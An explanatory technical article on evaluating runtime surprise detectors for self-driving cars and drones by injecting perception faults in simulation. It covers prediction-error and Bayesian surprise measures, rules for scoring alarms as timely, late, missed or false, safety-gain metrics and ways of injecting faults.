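# Testing runtime surprise detectors by injecting perception faults in simulation

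## What a surprise detector is and what the test asks of it

A surprise detector is a type of runtime monitor, a component that checks an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a drone, while it operates. The surprise detector raises an alarm when observations differ from what was expected. Runtime monitors matter most for perception, which turns sensor data into a description of the world. Perception now relies heavily on neural networks, and the methods for proving a network's output correct do not scale to networks as large as a car's object detector.

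A surprise detector's alarm is useful only if it comes when perception goes wrong, and early enough to act on. Fault injection tests this. Engineers corrupt the perception system's output or alter the simulated world, and record whether and when the detector fires. They use simulation because the simulator records the true scene exactly and crashes there hurt nobody.

### From sensor to action

When a car approaches a pedestrian who is about to cross, its camera records an image as an array of pixel values. An object detector, usually a neural network trained on many labelled images, turns the array into a list of objects. A tracker links each object to its earlier positions and predicts its path, while a localiser works out where the car is. A fusion stage then places these results in one coordinate frame to form the world model, which Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) compare to an annotated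 map of the surroundings in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the world model in two. The local model holds the current state of the scene (the road layout, the other vehicles, the pedestrian), and the domain model holds the rules for how the scene changes, such as the physics of braking. The action system uses both to plan what the car does next.

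A monitor can attach at any step of this path. Traditionally, it sits at the end, as a guard that checks each planned action and overrides dangerous ones. Engineers can build the guard from conventional software and verify it thoroughly. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that the guard essentially simulates the proposed action against the world model. If the object detector missed the pedestrian, the world model contains no pedestrian, so the guard simulates the car driving along an empty road and approves the plan. Better logic in the guard would not help, because the guard has no information about the pedestrian.

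One remedy is to give the guard its own sensors. Automatic emergency braking does this with a radar and simple control laws, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept it as a last line of defence. But its interventions are harsh, and an unnecessary one can cause a rear-end collision. A guard with richer perception would need its own neural networks, so the original doubt would apply to it too.

Jha and colleagues therefore focus assurance on the world model itself. They ask that it be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the real world. The reverse need not hold. The model may contain an obstacle that does not exist, which causes some needless caution, but it must not omit one that the car could hit.

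The model can also misrepresent an object after the sensors have detected it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the following seconds the lidar, a laser scanner, labelled her "other", vehicle, bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the tracker stopped using her earlier positions to project her path, so it never established a trajectory for her.

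### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering has standard terms for the steps by which a system goes wrong. In Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, a failure is a departure from specified or implicitly expected behaviour. An error is an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a design mistake or the failure of a component. In the pedestrian example, the fault is a gap in the training data, the error is the missing entry in the object list, and the failure is the collision.

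Whether something is called a fault or a failure depends on which system is being described. The missing entry is a failure of the object detector, and that failure is in turn a fault in one component of the car. This is why engineers speak of injecting a perception fault even when they only delete a line from perception's output.

A surprise detector has to act after the error and before the failure. Not every fault leads to a failure. If an engineer edits the object list to delete a car parked three streets away, the data change but the vehicle still drives the same way, so the fault is harmless.

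### Surprise as prediction error

Conventional perception works from effect to cause, starting with an image and inferring the objects that produced it. This inference is fragile because many different scenes can produce the same image. Predictive processing, a theory of how brains perceive, works from cause to effect. A world model predicts the next sensor readings, and the sensing side returns the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual readings. For example, a lane finder receives a prediction of where the markings should be in the next frame, searches near there, and returns the offset.

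Designers have to choose the level at which to predict. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022), in a later talk under the same title, reject individual pixels as too low a level, since details such as colour are irrelevant, and favour the list of detected objects. The drawback is that the detector then checks its prediction against the output of a neural network, which may itself be wrong.

The system treats small prediction errors as routine and adjusts the model slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby call a large error a surprise. They base the response to a surprise on dual-process theories of the mind, which separate fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). In their design, System 1 runs the prediction loop, and a surprise triggers System 2, which reasons with a broader domain model.

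Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a car that has tracked a vehicle some distance ahead and predicted its motion correctly for some time. When the vehicle disappears from the object list, the prediction error is large because vehicles do not simply vanish. System 2 may then hypothesise that an undetected object, such as a white truck against clouds, now stands between them. It adds the hypothetical truck to the model to guide the search in later frames, and the car can change lanes as a precaution. A Tesla crash involving an overturned truck in Taiwan on 1 June 2020 prompted the example.

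The advantage of this alarm is that it does not depend on recognising the truck. In this example, however, it works only if the car was already tracking something that the truck then hid. On an empty road, the same undetected truck removes nothing from the object list, so the alarm would have to come from another failed prediction, such as when lane markings that should be visible are not.

System 2's response depends on how widespread the surprise is. A large error from a single sensor suggests a passing glitch, so the system can ignore that sensor for a while. Large errors from many sensors suggest that the world has changed, so the model must change too. Sometimes it makes sense to move the car, for instance into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles the cameras. These responses take time, so even an accurate alarm is of little use if it comes too late for the system to respond. Salay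 and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, propose a related two-speed design and concede that slow reasoning is not an option when an object suddenly appears in front of the vehicle.

System 2 also works to prevent surprises. Jha and colleagues have it add "ghosts" to the model, which are low-probability objects in places the sensors cannot see, such as a possible car behind a truck. If a real car then emerges, the model has already allowed for it, so the detector is correct not to raise an alarm. A tester who expected one would wrongly count its absence as a failure.

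In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, Roy, Cobb and colleagues implemented the two-level idea for image classification and object detection. Their first layer learns which combinations of input, output and explanation are normal for the monitored network. The second relates the objects in a scene to one another, so it can flag familiar objects in an unusual arrangement.

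### Two ways to measure surprise

"Large" needs a scale. For objects with a position and a speed, the standard one comes from the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a moving object through noisy measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe predictive processing as rather like a Kalman filter for complex data. The filter's measure of surprise is the normalised innovation squared:

d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν, with ν = z − H x̂ and S = H P Hᵀ + R

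Here z is the new measurement, such as the observed distance to the car ahead, and x̂ is the state that the filter predicted before the measurement arrived, such as distance and speed. The matrix H converts a state into the measurement that state should produce. The innovation ν is the prediction error. P is the covariance matrix of the predicted state, which describes the prediction's uncertainty, and R is the covariance matrix of the sensor's noise. P and R together give S, the expected spread of ν. The superscript ᵀ marks a transpose and ⁻¹ an inverse. The result d² is a single number without units.

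If the filter predicts a car at 40 metres and the sensor measures it at 43, the error is 3 metres. With an expected spread of 1 metre (S = 1), d² is 9. With a spread of 3 metres (S = 9), d² is only 1, and the same error is unremarkable. When the filter's predictions are very uncertain, only a large error will register as a surprise.

When the filter's assumptions hold, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as z has components. For a single component, d² exceeds 6.63 by chance one per cent of the time, so at ten frames a second a threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm about every ten seconds for each tracked object. Designers therefore raise the threshold or wait for several large errors in a row, and either choice delays true alarms. The formula also needs a measurement, and a vehicle that vanishes supplies no z, so a detector for the Taiwan case needs an additional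 rule for predicted objects that match no measurement.

Labels and intentions do not fit this scheme, because they are not distances. Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi introduced, covers them by measuring how far an observation shifts the probabilities that an observer assigns to different states of the world. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old probabilities to the new:

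D_KL[p(s|o) ‖ p(s)] = Σₛ p(s|o) · log₂( p(s|o) / p(s) )

Here, s is a possible state of the world and o is the observation. The prior p(s) is the probability of the state before the observation, the posterior p(s|o) is its probability afterwards, and Σₛ sums over all the states under consideration. D_KL denotes the divergence, and the double bar separates the two distributions it compares. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. *Novelty or Surprise?* reports that Itti and Baldi preferred to call this unit a "wow".

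Jha and colleagues describe a van with a bicycle painted on its rear. If the model gives 99 per cent to "van" and 1 per cent to "bicycle", and a closer view moves both to 50 per cent, the formula yields about 2.3 bits. If the model had started at 60 and 40 per cent, a move to 50 per cent each would yield 0.03 bits.

Bayesian surprise differs from surprisal, defined as −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability of the observation. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* expresses surprisal as Bayesian surprise plus a term for how improbable the observation remains, on average, under the states the observer now considers likely. Itti and Baldi illustrated the difference with television static, an example that *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells. Every frame of static is a very improbable pattern, so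 surprisal stays high as long as the static lasts. Bayesian surprise is high only at first, because the viewer's beliefs change when the static appears and then settle. A camera that starts to deliver pure noise would have the same effect on a detector, provided "broken camera" is among the states it considers. An alarm based on Bayesian surprise would sound at the onset and might then fade while the camera is still broken.

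### What different detectors read

A detector can use signals other than prediction error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) sorts external monitors by where in the perception pipeline they get their data. That location largely determines which faults a detector can notice.

Some detectors use only the input image. A common design trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on normal images. At run time, the detector flags images that the network reconstructs poorly as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Because such a detector doesn't use the perception system's output, a separate team can develop it, but it also flags unusual images that the perception system handles well and misses the system's errors on ordinary images.

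Other detectors record which of the network's artificial neurons become active on the training data and raise an alarm when the pattern is unfamiliar. This follows the network's computation more closely. The layer to monitor still has to be chosen by trial, and Ferreira and colleagues report that different layers and methods work best on different datasets.

Detectors based on prediction error compare the perception system's current output with what its earlier outputs implied. The simplest are consistency checks, such as a rule that an object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. A similar rule could flag an object whose label keeps changing, as the pedestrian's did before the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

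The remaining family of detectors checks whether different sources agree. A lidar can check the geometry of a scene that a network has segmented from camera images, and a second camera can expose objects that the first one missed. The benefit depends on the sources making errors independently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) calculate that if five independent sensors each find 90 per cent of the objects (a recall of 0.9), a majority vote finds 99.1 per cent. They also warn that sensors may consistently fail to identify an object that was absent from the training data, in which case they would agree on the wrong answer.

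Published results are a weak guide to choosing among these designs. Ferreira and colleagues note that several methods performed unsatisfactorily in their own earlier study, despite good results in the original papers.

### What the test has to establish

Jha and colleagues sketch an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Under this assurance case, any system that relies on surprise must meet two requirements.

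The first condition is that small prediction errors must guarantee a safely approximate model, so that no dangerous misperception passes without surprise. Jha and colleagues give the counterexample of a system "blind to red cars". Its sensors report no red cars, so the model predicts none, and the next frame confirms the prediction. Prediction error stays near zero until the collision. A sensor that places every object ten feet too far to the left could be equally self-consistent. They call such faults systemic because they cover a significant region of the input space and last for significant periods. They would look for these faults during development by rendering a simulated world, letting perception build its model, and comparing that model with the original over a few million simulated miles, with some rain and fog added.

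The second obligation is that the response to a surprise must keep the model safely approximate. The proposed response to a brief, local fault is to freeze or extrapolate the affected values for a few frames, or to trust other sensors. Errors that persist, or that several sensors share, go to the slower reasoning level. How that level handles them is left to each system.

Comparing the built model with the simulated world tests perception, but it does not show how the detector would respond to a fault that this test missed. In the last sentence before their conclusion, Jha and colleagues write that the critical next step is to assess confidence that "surprises are always generated when they should be", and suggest that fault injection in simulation might do this. They name two places to inject faults: the interpretation of the sensors and the modelled world presented to the sensors. They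 report no experiment because the paper is purely conceptual.

The experiment tests whether the alarm comes early enough for the system to respond, given that perception has gone wrong in a way that matters to the task. Driving on real roads is a poor way to test this because relevant failures are rare. Jha and colleagues cite estimates, including one by the RAND Corporation, that demonstrating acceptable safety by mileage alone would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of test miles. Simulation removes the wait, although the number of runs still limits how high a detection coverage anyone can claim. When a failure does occur on a real road, nobody can replay the same seconds without it to learn whether the detector would have fired anyway.

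The failures engineers learn about in service are mostly those that set off an alarm or ended in a visible incident, and driving more miles would not change this. A count of surprises on the road omits misperceptions that caused no surprise. If a car fails to detect another car and happens not to hit it, its log shows an empty lane and a small prediction error, just as it would if the lane had been empty.

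## Deciding which alarms count as correct, late, missed or false

A test campaign produces a record of injected faults and a record of alarms. To score the detector from these records, the tester needs a rule that specifies what an alarm should respond to, how large a perception error must be to count, and how soon the alarm must come. Each of these choices can change whether the detector is judged good or bad, so the tester has to fix the rule before the first run. Otherwise, the tester can usually find a rule under which the detector did well.

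Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, defined their hazards before injecting sensor faults into openpilot, a driver-assistance program. The hazards were following the vehicle ahead too closely, braking to a standstill with no vehicle ahead, and leaving the lane. Checkers in the code recorded when any of them occurred. The log also held the times of the fault and any alerts, so the tester could see whether an alert came before the hazard and by how much.

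*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) sets numeric limits for similar hazards. A run is hazardous if the car comes within 1.0 metre of the closest obstacle in its path, or drifts 0.80 metres from the centre of its lane. Fifty fault-free ("golden") runs of each scenario serve as the reference. If the car breaks one of these limits in a golden run, the tester cannot attribute that hazard to the injected fault.

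The alarm threshold should also be set in advance, on data that the test does not reuse. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tuned thresholds for 24 monitors of image classifiers in 864 experiments. They first chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of errors that set off an alarm). In 116 of the experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every image in the evaluation set. They attributed this to imbalanced tuning data. If 80 per cent of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that always alarms has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and a high F1 of 0.89. They then tried balancing the data, and also tried replacing F1 with the g-mean, the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct outputs accepted, which is zero for a monitor that always alarms.

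### Three targets for an alarm

Researchers have used three criteria for a correct alarm: the input is unusual, perception's output is wrong, or the error endangers the task. An alarm can be correct under one criterion and false under another.

Whether an alarm counts as correct or false depends on whether the detector is meant to flag unusual input or wrong output. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. At a brightness factor of 2, their network's accuracy fell from about 94 to 80 per cent. If the network still labels a brightened cat "cat", an alarm is correct for a detector of unusual input but false for a detector of wrong output. It is also unclear where "unusual" begins, because accuracy declined gradually as the brightness rose, with no obvious cutoff.

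Suppose the object detector misses a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a clear day, on a familiar kind of road. Nothing about the image is unusual, so an alarm would be false if the target is unusual input, but correct under the other two targets.

Guérin and colleagues measured how often this second kind of mismatch occurs. They simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, using their knowledge of which images they had altered or brought in from elsewhere, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. The detector did best on images of classes the network had never learned, since every answer to those is wrong. It still missed more than 7 per cent of all errors in most of these experiments, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more with altered lighting, blur or deliberate attacks.

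Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, score every alarm twice, once for spotting unusual input and once for cancelling a wrong answer. The exception is an image from a class the classifier was not trained on, for which an alarm is always correct and the lack of one always counts as a miss. In their tests, alarms also lowered performance on unaltered traffic signs. The classifier alone scored 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but adding any one of three monitors reduced the score to between 0.50 and 0.64.

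The remaining distinction is between a wrong output and a dangerous one. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Standard detection scores penalise both misses equally. If the detector is meant to flag any wrong output, an alarm about the parked car is correct, even though the self-driving car could have driven on without it.

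Kaul and colleagues grade such errors by calculating how hard the car would have to brake or steer. Across two large driving datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of perception errors fell below their thresholds for concern. A detector scored on catching wrong outputs could therefore get most of its score from errors that hardly matter. Even a vehicle in the car's own lane that went undetected for about 16 seconds required braking of at most 2.4 m/s², compared with the 10 m/s² they assume for an emergency stop. These figures come from recorded drives in which no car reacted to the errors, and Kaul and colleagues warn against using them in place of tests in which the car does react.

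The danger of a perception fault also depends on where the car is. In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a given probability of perception failure does more harm on the open road than at an intersection when speed is high, and less when speed is low. A list of dangerous faults made for one set of scenarios may therefore be wrong for another.

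A surprise detector should be judged mainly on whether it detects danger to the task. Wrong perception output is also worth recording, because it helps explain why the detector fired. The same distinction applies to monitors for AI agents, which may raise alarms about harmless changes.

When alarms are scored by whether the fault was dangerous, a fault can look harmless only because the detector fired and the car braked. The tester therefore has to find out what the fault would have done with the alarm disconnected. In their 2025 survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe simulator studies that run the same scenario with and without the monitor. Comparing the runs shows which accidents the monitor prevented and which interventions were unnecessary. The labels apply only to the vehicle under test, since a more cautious planner might avoid a crash that the same fault would cause in another vehicle.

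### How large an error counts

The simulator provides the true position x of an object or of the vehicle itself, and perception reports an estimate x̂, so the perception error is x − x̂. The tester should compare perception with the true scene of the same run rather than with a fault-free golden run. Perception makes errors in the golden run too, and once the fault has changed how the car drives, the two runs no longer show the same scene.

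Lists of objects have to be matched before one can be subtracted from the other. The usual method compares each reported box with the true boxes and calculates the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes match if their IoU reaches a chosen threshold. A reported box that matches no true box is a phantom, and a true box that matches no reported box is a miss. If a reported box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to one side, the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. This counts as a correct detection at the common threshold of 0.5, but as both a miss and a phantom at 0.7.

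Estimates of distance or angle are never exactly right, so the tester needs a tolerance. A round number would do for a first trial, but it wouldn't be based on safety. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, base the tolerance on how much error the controller can withstand. In their example, a neural network uses camera images to estimate a simulated taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line. The aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the line, and they set the tolerance at 1.3 metres for distance and 7 degrees for heading.

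The controller uses model predictive control, which plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. For each plan, it calculates every position the aircraft could reach if the estimates were wrong by any amount within the tolerance, and it accepts the plan only if all these positions are safe. Because the aircraft steers by these estimates, an error now affects its position several steps later, so subtracting 1.3 from 6 would not be enough.

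Sinha and colleagues treat the size of the tolerance as a design choice. A wide tolerance forces the controller to drive cautiously even when perception works well, while a narrow one makes the system abandon its task over small errors. They advise making the tolerance wide enough to cover at least the errors that occur in reasonable conditions. For a controller without such a guarantee, the tester can search for the tolerance in simulation by increasing the error until the vehicle breaks a safety limit. A tolerance found this way has weaker support than a guaranteed one, because an error that drifts or changes sign may do more damage than a constant error of the same size.

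An error that exceeds the tolerance still may not lead to an accident. Sinha and colleagues calibrated their detector on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more, with the aircraft braking to a stop whenever the detector fired. At a risk limit of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80 per cent of the runs in which the detector stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure. In the rest, the stop was unnecessary. The detector hardly ever fired in runs without an excessive error, so most of these unnecessary stops were probably correct by the tolerance.

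### When the alarm is due

An alarm is in time if the system can still respond safely, so the deadline depends on the response. For braking, Kaul and colleagues give a formula that a tester can adapt:

a = Δv² / (2 (R − Δv · t))

Here R is the distance to the object, Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on it, and t is the delay between sensing and braking, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The result a is the constant braking that brings the closing speed to zero just as the car reaches the object. This version assumes that the object keeps a constant speed. Solving for R gives the distance at which the car must have its alarm:

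R = Δv · t + Δv² / (2a)

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle and can brake at 5 m/s². The required distance is 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres. If the injected fault deletes the vehicle from the object list at 60 metres, the deadline falls 2.2 seconds later, when the car has covered the 33 metres in between. Kaul and colleagues measure R to the object's centre, so a real deadline would need a few metres of margin.

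At 30 m/s, the same braking needs 99 metres, so the deadline passes before the fault begins and no detector could meet it. Full emergency braking at 10 m/s² would need 54 metres, which leaves 0.2 seconds. A detector that waits for three large errors in a row, at ten frames a second, would use all of that time. The scoring rule should state how to treat runs in which no alarm could have helped. It is best to report them separately, because counting them as missed alarms would penalise the detector for the car's limits, and a danger would go unreported if they were left out.

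Responses other than braking have different deadlines. Handing control to a human driver takes longer, and Ferreira and colleagues call it hazardous in their survey when the situation demands a fast reaction. They also point out that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

Sinha and colleagues set a stricter deadline, the first time step at which the error exceeds the tolerance. An alarm one step later counts as missed. They can promise safety up to that step because the controller always keeps ready a fallback plan that does not depend on the camera. In one of their simulations, a drone must cross a strip of ground where landing is unsafe, such as a busy road. Their controller crosses only once it has found a plan for landing safely on the far side. A simpler controller looked for a fallback only after perception had failed, so even an immediate alarm came too late and the drone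 crash-landed in the unsafe strip.

The time window must also start when the injected fault begins. If any alarm before the deadline counted as correct, a detector that fired at the start of every run would never be scored as missing a fault. An alarm that comes before the fault cannot be a response to it, so the tester should count it as false and check whether the detector also fires in the golden run.

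### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting alarms does not show how much safer the monitored system is, or how much of its work it still gets done. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this:

- Safety gain: SG = mean of [S(f, m) − S(f)]
- Residual hazard: RH = mean of [S(f*) − S(f, m)]
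- Availability cost: AC = mean of [M(f) − M(f, m)]

The score S measures how safely things go after a perception output, and the score M measures progress with the task. Perception alone is f, perception with the monitor is (f, m), and error-free perception is f*. The mean is over all test cases. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Together they equal the hazard of the system without a monitor. Availability cost is the progress lost because of the monitor.

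The tester has to supply S and M, and this choice determines the target. Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this in the driving simulator CARLA. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the test car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if image contrast drops too low or if the detector's bounding boxes behave implausibly, for instance by appearing suddenly in front of the car. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and scored the same monitor in two ways.

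| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of perception errors and rarely interfered without cause. When scored on accidents instead, it prevented only half of them, and the car lost 80 per cent of its driving time. False alarms matter much more in the accident score because a stop ends the drive. A needless alarm early in a run counts as one mistake in the perception score, but in the accident score every frame that would have followed counts as lost driving time. Even the accident results are too optimistic, since the simulated car stopped completely from one frame to the next. With a realistic braking distance, some of the alarms that prevented an accident would have come too late.

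Needless alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a drone that looks for an emergency landing site while a monitor rejects doubtful candidates. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured on individual candidates, but only 0.108 when measured on where the drone finally landed. In some cases the latter gain was negative because the monitor had rejected a good site.

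### A landing study scored with these measures

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used the same measures for aircraft that land by camera, where a neural network has to find the runway in each image. They tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images, each with one runway, and required an IoU of 0.7. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or made a false detection.

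They built three monitors. A conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the approach the system was designed for. An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edge detail, and rejects images with values that were rare in the training data. An internals monitor compares values from one of the network's last layers with the values that layer produced for correct detections in training.

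| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internals | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Conditions and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Conditions and internals | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Image and internals | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

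Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.202 in every row, as they should, apart from rounding. All the figures are shares of the whole test set, which makes the monitors look better than they are. A residual hazard of 0.202 means the network was wrong on about 447 images. With the conditions and image monitors together, the figure falls to 0.127, so the pair still accepts about 281 wrong detections and catches only 37 per cent of the errors. Its availability cost of 0.275 means it refuses about 608 correct detections, roughly a third of all the correct ones. Only about one refusal in five is for an actual error.

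Pairing the conditions monitor with the internals monitor leaves the same residual hazard at a cost of 0.203, so on these images it is the better choice. This changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With the mildest level of Gaussian noise, the network was wrong on 32 per cent of images. The internals monitor still let through most of those errors. The image monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero, but it did so by rejecting nearly every image, including the 68 per cent that the network got right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable for rare conditions, but they conclude from their results as a whole that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

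In this study, the detector is meant to flag wrong outputs, judged one image at a time. No aircraft flies the approach, so alarms have no deadline, and the table doesn't show which errors would have spoiled a landing. Part of the availability loss is also debatable, because the test set includes images from outside the intended approach. Rejecting a correct detection on one of those images counts as a loss, although the system was never meant to operate in those conditions.

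### From campaign rates to ordinary trips

Suppose a tester makes 400 runs with an injected fault and 400 clean runs. With the alarm disconnected, 120 of the faulted runs become dangerous and the other 280 stay harmless. The detector fires in 90 of the dangerous runs, and in 72 of these it fires before the deadline. It also fires in 70 of the harmless faulted runs and 12 of the clean runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Rate |
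|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault, alarm in time | 72 of 120 | 60% |
| Dangerous fault, alarm too late | 18 of 120 | 15% |
| Dangerous fault, no alarm | 30 of 120 | 25% |
| Harmless fault, alarm | 70 of 280 | 25% |
| No fault, alarm | 12 of 400 | 3% |

The detection coverage is 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent count as missed because the alarm was late or absent. Ignoring the deadline would have raised the coverage to 75 per cent. The 70 alarms on harmless faults should be reported separately, because whether they count as correct depends on the detector's target. None was necessary for the task, but many may have correctly reported a wrong output. Counting them as false alarms would make the detector seem more erratic than it is, and counting them as successes would credit it for detecting faults that did not matter.

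Over all 800 runs, the safety gain is 72/800 = 0.09, the residual hazard is 48/800 = 0.06, and the availability cost, which counts every run with an unnecessary alarm, is 82/800, or about 0.10. If the tester added 3,200 clean runs with the same rate of false alarms, the safety gain would drop to 0.018 and the residual hazard to 0.012, although the detector had not changed. The rates in the table would stay the same, so testers should report them as well.

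These rates still do not give the chance that a particular alarm is justified. That depends on how common dangerous faults are, and a campaign makes them common on purpose. Here, 90 of the 172 alarms, just over half, accompany a dangerous fault. Suppose that in ordinary use one trip in 10,000 has such a fault, and treat each trip as one run. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarmed trips with a dangerous fault is

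p · c / (p · c + (1 − p) · q)

where p is the frequency of dangerous faults (0.0001), c is the chance of an alarm when there is one (0.75), and q is the chance of an alarm when there is none (0.03). In 10,000 trips, the detector fires on average 0.75 times for a dangerous fault and about 300 times for no reason. Only about one alarmed trip in 400 is justified. If late alarms do not count as justified, it is about one in 500. Harmless faults make little difference. If they were as common relative to dangerous ones as in the campaign, they would add less than one alarm.

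Even if the detector caught every dangerous fault, the alarm would be justified in only about one in 300 trips that had one. Reducing false alarms from 3 per cent of trips to 0.03 per cent would raise the share of justified alarms to one in five, but 400 clean runs are far too few to confirm such a low false-alarm rate with a useful confidence interval.

Real trips also last longer than simulated runs. If a run lasts 30 seconds and a trip lasts 20 minutes, the trip contains 40 such stretches. If each stretch independently has a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 70 per cent of fault-free trips would have at least one. Passengers might not notice if the car responded by leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. If it responded with an emergency stop, most trips would include at least one unnecessary stop, with some risk of a collision from behind each time.

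## Choosing where to inject the fault and how to model it

The worked example above started from a given set of 400 injected faults. In a real campaign, the tester has to choose the faults, and the measured coverage holds only for faults like the ones chosen.

A tester who wants a car to miss a pedestrian can surround the pedestrian with fog, cover part of the camera image, corrupt the object detector's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or delete the pedestrian from the list of detected objects. Each method can leave the pedestrian off the list, and the car then drives on in the same way. A monitor may still respond differently to the four methods, because it reads only part of the data between the scene and the list.

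### Changing the simulated scene

A simulator can fill the street with fog, lower the sun, or place an object on the road that was absent from the network's training data. It can also change how things move, for example by making the road icy, so that the vehicle ahead may slide when the world model predicts that it will stop. The simulator renders new sensor data from the altered scene and the perception system processes them as usual, so the effects of such a fault can reach every monitor.

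Changing the scene also keeps the details consistent with one another. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, painted lens flare onto still photographs but left it out of their driving simulations. Real flare depends on the sun's position and shifts as the vehicle moves, and their simulator already renders it.

This method takes a lot of computing because, as *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) points out, a simulated camera has to produce images at the resolution and frame rate of the real one. *PEM* also cites evidence that networks transfer poorly between synthetic and real images, so perception may fail in the simulator for reasons unrelated to the fog.

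The tester also has little control over the resulting perception error. The object detector may still find the pedestrian in the fog, which makes the fault harmless. On the icy road, perception may report the sliding vehicle accurately. A surprise detector based on prediction error should fire because the world model is wrong about the road, but a tester who counts only perception errors would score this as a false alarm.

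### Corrupting the sensor data

The next option is to leave the scene alone and alter the sensor data before they reach perception. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues described an early tool for this, the Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector (AVFI), in the 2018 workshop paper *AVFI*. They connected it to the CARLA simulator, where a neural network drove a car using one camera on the bonnet. AVFI intercepted each image, added noise, water drops, or a solid or transparent patch, and passed the result to the network.

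AVFI could also inject timing faults by holding back the network's output for some frames and then replaying or dropping it. The simulation ran at 15 frames a second, so the longest delay, 30 frames, lasted two seconds. Traffic violations per kilometre rose markedly as the delay increased. AVFI could also add noise to the network's weights.

AVFI measured driving performance by missions completed, violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from the injection to a violation. It did not test a detector, but the time to a violation is still useful as an upper limit on an alarm's deadline.

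Later toolkits offer many more faults. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues released 94 fault routines with *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels. The toolkit labels every frame with the fault it contains, so a tester can compare alarms with the affected frames. The examples use recorded drives, in which the car cannot react to the fault. To see how a fault changes the driving, the tester would have to connect the routines to a simulator.

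Editing an image takes little compute, but the simulator still has to render the image and the whole perception system has to process it. The edits are only partly realistic because they reproduce the symptom of a fault, such as a blurred image, without simulating the lens that caused it.

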